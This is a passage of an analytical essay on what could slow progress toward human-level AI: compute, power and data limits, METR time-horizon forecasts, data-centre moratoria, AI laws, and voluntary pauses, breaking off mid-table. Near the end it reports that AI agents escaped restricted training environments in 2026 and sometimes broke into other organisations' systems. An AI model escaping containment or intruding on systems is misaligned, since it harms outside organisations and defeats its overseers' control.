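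The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, simpler arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama 3.1 used, or 6 gigawatts.

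These ceilings have so far proved rather low for power. Epoch AI expected all the AI data centres in the United States to have roughly 30 gigawatts by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI now forecasts that it alone will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. It may not reach that, but its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025.

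The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI finds that the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would grow another 400-fold in 3.7 years and reach the ceiling estimated in 2024 by early 2029. Companies rarely publish these numbers, so newer runs may already be larger.

Training data could run short sooner than the table suggests. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that the most efficient current designs need about 240 tokens (short pieces of text) for each parameter they use, instead of the 20 that researchers used to assume. A training run of 4 × 10^27 operations would then need 400 trillion tokens instead of about 115 trillion. Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, contains about 240 trillion. But developers can repeat text several times, add images and video,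 or train models on problems and answers that other models write, so a shortage of text is more likely to make progress more expensive than to stop it.

### Longer building times

Companies may build more slowly than these ceilings allow. In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that computing power would grow more slowly because larger projects take longer. A company can rent a few hundred processors almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months. Building a data centre takes one to two years, or two to three if it has its own large power plant, and building a new chip factory takes four to five.

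Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, because they can't be sure of the returns. Edelman and Ho expect them to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide about the next. As projects take longer, investors have to wait longer for that information. Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result.

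OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute in 2025, and this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Edelman and Ho put the date at around 2035. A trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases away, so adding a year of delay for each would give only about 2032. The later date assumes that the delays accumulate, presumably because one project has to earn money before the next can start. Edelman and Ho are also unsure how much delay each tenfold increase adds. Near the end of the article they give a figure of eight months, and they consider four months plausible. They also note that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such projects typically take up to two years.

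The slowdown has not yet reached the leading companies. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that spending on compute is rising about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, faster than the growth rate Edelman and Ho started from. Growth is slower worldwide, where the computing power of newly sold AI chips has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI finds some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next chip.

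The record size for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two much larger sites should then bring the record back towards its trend by early 2028. A gap of a year or so between records need not delay AI by a year, because developers can train a model across several sites and a company's total compute can keep growing in the meantime.

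OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole only by taking a larger share of its chips. At the end of 2025 they used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute. If they start at 20% and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry grew about that fast, which would require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year from perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027. Josh You, who made this calculation for Epoch AI, thinks that would be feasible only if AI was already accelerating economic growth dramatically.

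### Time horizons and the growth of compute

To estimate how much such a slowdown would delay AI, a forecaster needs to know how ability depends on compute. One measure of ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures time horizons mostly on software and research tasks. It records or estimates how long skilled people need for each task, tests the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

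A model with a four-hour horizon usually finishes a four-hour task much faster than a person would. Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the measure, writes in a note for METR that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks. He adds that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require working with others. A long horizon is therefore far from proof of human-level AI.

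From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which the growth in compute causes the growth in horizons. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used for training, and A the gain from better methods. The horizon depends on effective compute through some function F:

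Y = F(AC)

If a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of A + growth of C)

Methods improve because researchers run experiments. Let E be the compute they use for those experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If methods improve too quickly for the available experiments, A^β outgrows E^λ and the improvement slows down. If they improve too slowly, it speeds up. It settles where the two grow together:

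growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this takes only months while compute is growing quickly. If training and experiments both keep a constant share of research compute, the two results combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, γ must have been roughly constant. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. These values give a multiplier of about 0.89, so ten times as much compute would lengthen the horizon almost eightfold. This is roughly consistent with OpenAI's record, since its compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

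In this model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of horizons, because methods slow down along with compute. In the earlier calculations, methods kept improving at their usual rate, so when compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, progress continued at 0.72 of its former pace rather than 0.5.

### The test and the projection

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Within each family, the methods are nearly identical and only the amount of compute differs. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from scores on standard benchmarks.

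A single slope fitted the 30 data points with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be perfect). The largest models did slightly worse than predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the larger models with less text per parameter. Developers have probably kept this ratio steadier across the models that METR usually tests. Correcting for the differences in text per parameter raised the R² to 0.949. The fit is good, but it covers only two families. It also supports only half of the model, because methods stay the same within a family, so the test can't show whether experiments drive improvements in methods.

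Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecast up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–30 rate, and that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep rising at its historical rate. In this projection, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the old trend suggests.

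Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the work remains when the slowdown begins. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so more of its growth has to happen at the slower rate. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason. At 50% reliability, a one-week horizon arrives two years late and a one-month horizon four years late. Going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month takes about two doublings, or 14 months at the old pace. In the projection it takes two years longer, so progress during that period must be running at a little over a third of the old pace.

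The delays could also be longer. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as compute grows, their equation fitted the data slightly better, and the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, as Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported. By the same arithmetic, going from 16 hours to a 167-hour working month takes 3.4 doublings. Horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so this would take about 13.5 months, or 27 if compute growth halves immediately.

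| 50% horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | At four months each | At half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 11 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 13.5 months | 27 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 56 months |

Assuming that horizons will grow at half their former pace may be too pessimistic for now. If the leading companies' compute growth fell from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold, the current rate for new chips worldwide, horizons would grow at about two thirds of their former pace. They would then take 20 months to reach a working month.

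### What has changed since the projection

The starting point is very uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because the best models already solve some of the hardest ones. It estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If the true value is 5 hours, reaching a working month takes 5.1 doublings, and halving the pace would delay it by 20 months. If the true value is 66 hours, it takes 1.3 doublings, and the delay would be only about five months.

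Horizons have also grown faster than the old trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold. Under the model, horizon growth should speed up this much only if compute growth also speeds up sharply, but OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, within its usual range.

One explanation for the acceleration is a single large improvement. From late 2024, developers greatly expanded a kind of training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. This training had used little compute before, so it could grow very quickly for a while without adding much to total compute. If so, the acceleration should fade once this training takes up a large share of compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Mythos may similarly have benefited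 from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain. If he is right, the jump is compatible with the model and should not be part of a long-term trend.

OpenAI has raised its spending plans since the forecast that Whitfill and colleagues used. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Their model depends on growth rates, so higher spending does not by itself prevent the slowdown. If OpenAI doubled its planned spending for every year, it would make a one-time gain, but its spending would still grow as slowly after 2028 as in the earlier forecast. To avoid the slowdown, it would have to raise its plans for the later years by a much larger percentage than for the earlier ones.

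Another criticism is that horizons overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines data that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI. With 80% reliability, models completed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

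A constant 33-fold gap would equal about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that slower growth is real, the benchmark trend overstates how fast the real-world horizon grows as well as how long it is, and a forecast based on the trend is too early even without a compute slowdown. However, four months is a short period, and researchers tend to give AI harder tasks as it improves.

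### Whether AI research can speed itself up without more compute

The most important objection is that Whitfill and colleagues assume experiments are the only thing that limits the search for better methods. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI methods so quickly that progress accelerates without additional chips. If that happens, a shortage of power or memory may hardly delay human-level AI.

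In an appendix, they add researchers to the model. Let L be the amount of research labour, and α its importance relative to experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

The cited estimate for OpenAI puts α at about 0.67. At that value, if the company's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Human researchers therefore make little difference to the result, though they would make much more if their number could rise along with the quality of the methods.

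AI researchers could do exactly that. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling the efficiency of the methods lets the same chips run twice as many of these systems. L then grows in proportion to A. With a fixed amount of compute, the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(αλ−β). It rises over time only if

α × (λ/β) > 1

With the OpenAI estimates, the left side is 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64, so progress would gradually slow even with AI doing all the research. The left side would reach 1 if each doubling of the methods' efficiency tripled the amount of useful research labour. That could happen if the new systems were better researchers as well as cheaper to run. The estimates come from a few years at one company, so the true value could be 1 or higher.

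Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), concludes that there is a good chance compute won't prevent a software intelligence explosion. More capable AI researchers could choose better experiments, stop failing ones earlier and learn more from small models. Better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

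Some experiments, however, cannot be replaced by smaller or faster ones. An idea that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and a two-month training run delays a million AI researchers as much as it delays ten people. The formula above may also overstate how easily labour can replace experiments, because it implies that enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If researchers need a minimum amount of compute to test each idea, adding researchers without adding compute eventually achieves nothing.

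METR has tried to measure how well AI does when its experiments cost money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. METR compared their progress with that of human contributors, who spent roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% improvement. The AI systems were better value than people only on budgets below a threshold, which ranged from zero to $3,300 depending on the model. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. They started from a program that volunteers had already made more than twenty times faster, so few easy gains remained.

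Stronger evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic, which reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

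METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published a report on 5 November, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmarks, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

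Outsiders cannot easily check any of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that somebody looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the same rate. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

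If METR is right, its finding counts against the assumption that research labour hardly matters. But Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year throughout, so its AI systems always had more chips for their experiments. The finding therefore doesn't show how much AI would accelerate research, if at all, without that growth in compute.

How long a slowdown in compute growth would delay human-level AI depends heavily on whether methods also improve more slowly. In one example, human-level AI would arrive in 2034 if compute kept growing fourfold a year and methods kept improving threefold a year, but compute grows only twofold a year from 2028. If methods slow down in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, AI arrives six years later, in 2040. If methods keep improving threefold a year, the delay is 2.3 years. If AI researchers raise the improvement in methods to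 ninefold a year, AI arrives about ten months earlier than in the original forecast.

A forecaster who takes possible shortages of power and memory chips into account should leave the chance of human-level AI before 2029 almost unchanged and move the later dates back by several years. If AI speeds up AI research, human-level AI will probably arrive early, perhaps before the shortages have much effect. Otherwise, it is more likely to arrive in the 2030s or later, after years of slower growth in computing power.

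## Regulation: nuclear power as precedent, and today's limits on data centres

Governments can also slow the growth of computing power deliberately. They can make data centres more expensive, delay their approval, or ban those above a certain size. Of these, only a size limit could stop progress rather than slow it, and every leading country would have to apply one. The usual precedent for heavy regulation is American nuclear power.

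### American reactors before and after the 1970s

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, more than in any other year. From 1975 to 1978 they ordered only 13, and then none for about thirty years. They eventually cancelled every order they had placed after 1973.

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared the "overnight" costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. The overnight cost excludes interest, as if the plant were built in one night. For American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, it rose by about 23% a year after inflation. For American reactors still unfinished then, it rose by 5–10% a year.

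Construction times also grew, from typically about six years for reactors begun in the late 1960s to more than ten for many of those begun in the 1970s. Delay adds to the cost because the builder pays interest on a plant that is not yet earning money. At 10% interest, spreading the same spending over twelve years instead of six raises the total cost by about 40%.

Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tightening regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant. Regulators often changed their requirements during construction, so crews had to redesign and replace finished work. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) broke the costs down item by item. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the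 containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase. On recent projects, labour productivity was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry expected.

These explanations overlap, because a rule that changes during construction also adds engineering and supervision work. This makes it hard to say exactly how much of the increase regulation caused. But low productivity would have raised costs under any rules, so Cohen's fourfold increase is probably too large to attribute to regulation alone.

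The timing also points to other causes. Orders collapsed about four years before Three Mile Island. Electricity demand had been growing by 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities cancelled coal plants as well. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but the country ended up with 104. Electricity use in 2000 was about a third of what 7% growth would have produced, so weak demand could explain a threefold shortfall, leaving another factor of three to be explained by regulation, construction costs and other causes.

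France built most of its reactors while American utilities were cancelling theirs. A single state-owned company built 58 of them to a few standard designs, and local opponents had few ways to stop it. Lovering and colleagues found that French costs rose by only a few per cent a year. South Korea also repeated standard designs, and its costs fell by roughly half between its first reactors and its later ones. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) objected that overnight costs leave out the expense of delays and that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures. Even if Korean costs only stayed level, the trend was very different from the American one. Both countries regulated safety, so regulation doesn't always make costs soar. Changing rules during construction and varying designs between sites seem to do more harm.

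AI developers are less vulnerable to regulation than the nuclear industry was. Data centres take much less time to build than reactors, so regulators have less time to change the rules during construction. Utilities could burn coal when reactors became too expensive, but AI developers have no substitute for compute and can pay much more for it. The American retreat from nuclear power also did not stop reactor construction in other countries.

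### Technologies that societies declined to pursue

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2022) lists other technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but held back from, including human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators kept these vaccines out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s.

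AI Impacts later studied several such cases as "technological temptations". One was the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many people offered to take part in one, but the first Covid-19 challenge study, in Britain, began only in 2021, after regulators had approved vaccines tested in slower, conventional trials.

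These cases weaken Vinge's argument that somebody will always build a useful technology regardless of the law. Ethics committees, national regulators and public distaste often held technologies back without a treaty. But Grace chose examples in which people showed restraint, so her list doesn't show how often restraint works. Few of these technologies were expected to earn companies as much money as AI already does, or gave countries as much reason to fear falling behind. Genetically modified crops may be a closer parallel. European governments kept most of them out, while farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina planted them widely.

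### Which limits on data centres are in force

Most new restrictions on AI apply to data centres. Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise. In the US, 66% of people oppose building more data centres in the country, according to an ABC News poll cited in American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*.

New York's one-year pause is in force under an executive order that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 14 July 2026. The order requires the state's environmental department to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centres of 50 megawatts or more while officials study their effects (Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*). The legislature passed a stricter bill on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes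 First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). It would apply to data centres of 20 megawatts or more and add permanent rules, including a requirement for 90% renewable energy by 2040 (BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026)). Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it (WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026)).

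Texas matters more because it has far more planned capacity. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to new grid connections for data centres until regulators had audited the projects (Fortune, 2026). In September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits too. The regulator resumed its reviews in mid-November, but the halt on grid connections continued (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). The grid operator, ERCOT, set 10 December as the date for its audit findings. Campaigners found that some construction permits had gone through during the pause. The first permit after the pause apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*).

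Abbott lost his bid for re-election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January. In New Mexico, governor-elect Deb Haaland has pledged to pause large new projects on her first day, and legislators are discussing an 18-month moratorium (KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*). Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt one town's project. She later barred data centres from state business development tax incentives (McGuireWoods, 2026). Pennsylvania has also chosen conditions over a pause, requiring developers who want to keep a tax exemption to plan to pay the full cost of their electricity, limit water use and consult local people (Spotlight PA, 2026).

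| State | In force in late November 2026 | Proposed or promised |
|---|---|---|
| New York | One-year pause on incomplete applications from 50 megawatts | Bill for a one-year pause from 20 megawatts, plus permanent rules |
| Texas | Halt on grid approvals | New moratorium from January |
| New Mexico | Local pauses only | Statewide pause from January |
| Pennsylvania | Conditions on a tax exemption | No statewide pause |
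| Maine | No business development tax incentives | Governor vetoed an 18-month pause |

European authorities acted earlier. Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centres in July 2019 and resumed about a year later with limits on growth. The Dutch government has since restricted the largest data centres to a few areas. In Denmark, the national grid operator paused new connection agreements in 2026 because requests far exceeded what the grid could supply.

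Congress has focused on who pays for the grid. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which Senate Republicans advanced in the autumn, would require state utility commissions to hold hearings and consider making large data centres pay their own electricity costs. American Journal News, a left-leaning outlet, notes that the commissions would not have to adopt such a standard. The bill would therefore not necessarily raise anyone's costs.

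### How much construction the pauses delay

Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. These states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41% of the American total, including 88.4 gigawatts in Texas. But Rystad Energy (2026), in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline*, expects a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 to delay only about 3 gigawatts. That is 2.5% of the 121 gigawatts the firm expects to open nationwide between 2027 and 2030. If the pauses lasted another year, they would delay more than 10 gigawatts.

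The estimates differ so much partly because many planned data centres will never be built. The queue at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times its grid's record demand, and the head of the state's utility commission says much of it won't come. Most pauses also exempt projects that already have approval, and Rystad Energy calculates that only 16% of the capacity it expects still needs approval. Ordinary construction delays already push nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027–28 past its planned year.

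In Rystad Energy's scenario with longer pauses, the country would have about 170 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177, or 4% less. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year would make up that difference in about eleven days. AI developers might lose more than 4% of their capacity, since the figures include data centres for other uses, but the delay would still be a matter of weeks.

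Suppose instead that all the projects Thomas counted were real and would have opened in the same year, and that the pauses stopped them all. If the United States installs 72% of the world's new AI compute, as it has since 2022, the world would lose about 30% of that year's additions. With compute otherwise growing fourfold and methods improving threefold, human-level AI would arrive about five weeks later. Developers could recover some of that time if the data centres opened after the pauses.

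Some projects will move. Tech:NYC, a trade group representing companies including Google and Meta, warned that New York's pause would encourage companies to invest elsewhere (WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026)). The group has an obvious interest in saying so, but its warning is plausible for companies that haven't yet chosen a site. Companies with land and a grid agreement have more reason to wait, and Rystad Energy expects them to build most of the delayed capacity by the end of 2030. The Trump administration also wants data centres on federal land, partly to get around local opposition, though Democrats in Congress have introduced bills to prevent this.

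A promised pause can even bring some work forward. Developers in Texas have a reason to get permits before Hinojosa takes office, so that they can start clearing land. Generating their own power won't exempt them, because the earlier pause also covered air permits for on-site power plants.

Permanent charges may matter more than temporary pauses. From January, Virginia will require large data centres to commit to 14-year contracts and provide security of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive has put the cost of a gigawatt AI data centre at $50–60 billion, so the security is at most about 3% of that, and the developer gets it back if it keeps to the contract. Such terms should deter speculative builders much more than the leading AI companies.

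### What AI laws require

Laws on AI itself mostly regulate how developers manage and disclose risks. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market.

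California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and each violation can cost them up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has added a requirement for independent audits.

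None of these laws limits how large a model a developer may train. The documentation and testing take staff time but cost little compared with training. New York's highest fine is about what OpenAI would spend on compute in half an hour under its plan to spend $50 billion in 2026. Europe's fines are much larger, and losing the European market would reduce a company's revenue, but the company could still train the model and sell it elsewhere.

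The laws could still make later limits easier to impose, because they already define which models count as large and give regulators information about incidents that might justify stricter rules. For now, though, even mild requirements meet resistance. In November, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI services warn users that answers may be inaccurate. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it, and she said it might conflict with constitutional free speech protections.

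### Bills to pause AI and the November elections

The broadest proposal in Congress is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It would ban new data centres and upgrades to existing ones until Congress passes an AI law that includes government review of products before release. S&P Global (2026) thinks the sweeping bill and its vague plan "suggest theatrics". VOA reports that in November Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, in a social media post rather than a bill.

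Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and voters approved nearly every local data-centre moratorium on the ballot, according to The National's *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). The new majority may restrict data centres further, but most of its members have not called for a halt. Of the 393 winning congressional candidates whose positions Data Center Watch examined in *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), 16% supported a ban or moratorium at some level of government, and 62% supported regulation or conditions.

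President Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" AI, and he can veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, and most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, too few for either. A federal pause before 2029 is unlikely unless an accident changes many minds, including those of some Republicans. State governors can act sooner, but they control permits and utilities, not the training of models.

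### How long each kind of rule could delay AI

Suppose again that compute grows fourfold and methods improve threefold each year, and that human-level AI would arrive in 2034. The table shows the effect of rules introduced worldwide in 2028 if spending and the improvement in methods continued as before.

| Rule's effect from 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|
| Compute costs 10% more | 2 weeks |
| Compute costs twice as much | 3 months |
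| Cost of compute rises an extra 23% a year, as early American reactors did | 6–7 months |
| Every new data centre opens a year later | 7 months |
| No further growth in total compute | 7–8 years |

A one-time increase in cost has little effect because compute grows so quickly. But if the rules frightened investors, the delay could be much longer, as it was for nuclear power. Whitfill and colleagues assume that methods improve more slowly once compute stops growing. If so, the estimate in the last row would also be too low.

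A cap on the size of individual training runs would be weaker than a cap on total compute, since developers could still run many smaller experiments and use the results to train better models within the limit. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run at the limit would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger would have at the start. To offset these gains, regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year.

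If the United States alone imposed a cap, the delay would depend on how soon developers elsewhere took the lead. Chinese developers are only months behind, but without American models to copy they might need several years to reach human-level AI. American companies would also try to train abroad unless the law forbade it.

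## Voluntary pauses: recombinant DNA in 1974 and AI companies in 2026

Developers can also slow down without a law requiring it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training for safety reasons, usually for a few weeks at a time. In the best-known precedent, biologists agreed in 1974 to postpone experiments that some of them were eager to do.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

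Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to give a human gut bacterium DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a simpler way to join DNA and copy it in bacteria. This meant that many other laboratories could soon do similar work.

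In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The scientists also called for an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew roughly when the moratorium would be reviewed.

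About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. They agreed to replace the moratorium with safeguards, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, with stricter safeguards for experiments judged more dangerous. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued detailed guidelines and made them a condition of its grants.

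The moratorium lasted seven months, but some experiments were delayed much longer. NIH did not approve the first of the weakened bacteria until around the end of 1976. Work close to Berg's original plan was delayed more than four years, until researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria in a maximum-security laboratory. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less dangerous to mice than the virus was. Meanwhile, the rest of the field moved quickly, and by 1978 the new company Genentech and its partners had made human insulin in bacteria.

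No one is known to have violated the 1974 moratorium, but researchers showed less restraint once they were racing each other. In early 1977, a San Francisco team competing to copy the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet approved. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

### The open letter of March 2023

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

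No laboratory followed the letter's recommendation. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5, but he presented this as what it had already planned and criticised the letter for lacking technical detail.

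Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of that year were too weak to show the dangers that researchers would have used the time to study. Berg and his colleagues, by contrast, knew they could use the extra months to assess particular experiments and design safeguards for them.

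### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The pauses in the summer and September of 2026 came after AI agents escaped the restricted environments where companies train and test them. In some cases, the agents also broke into other organisations' systems. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

| Company | What it stopped | Length |
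|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
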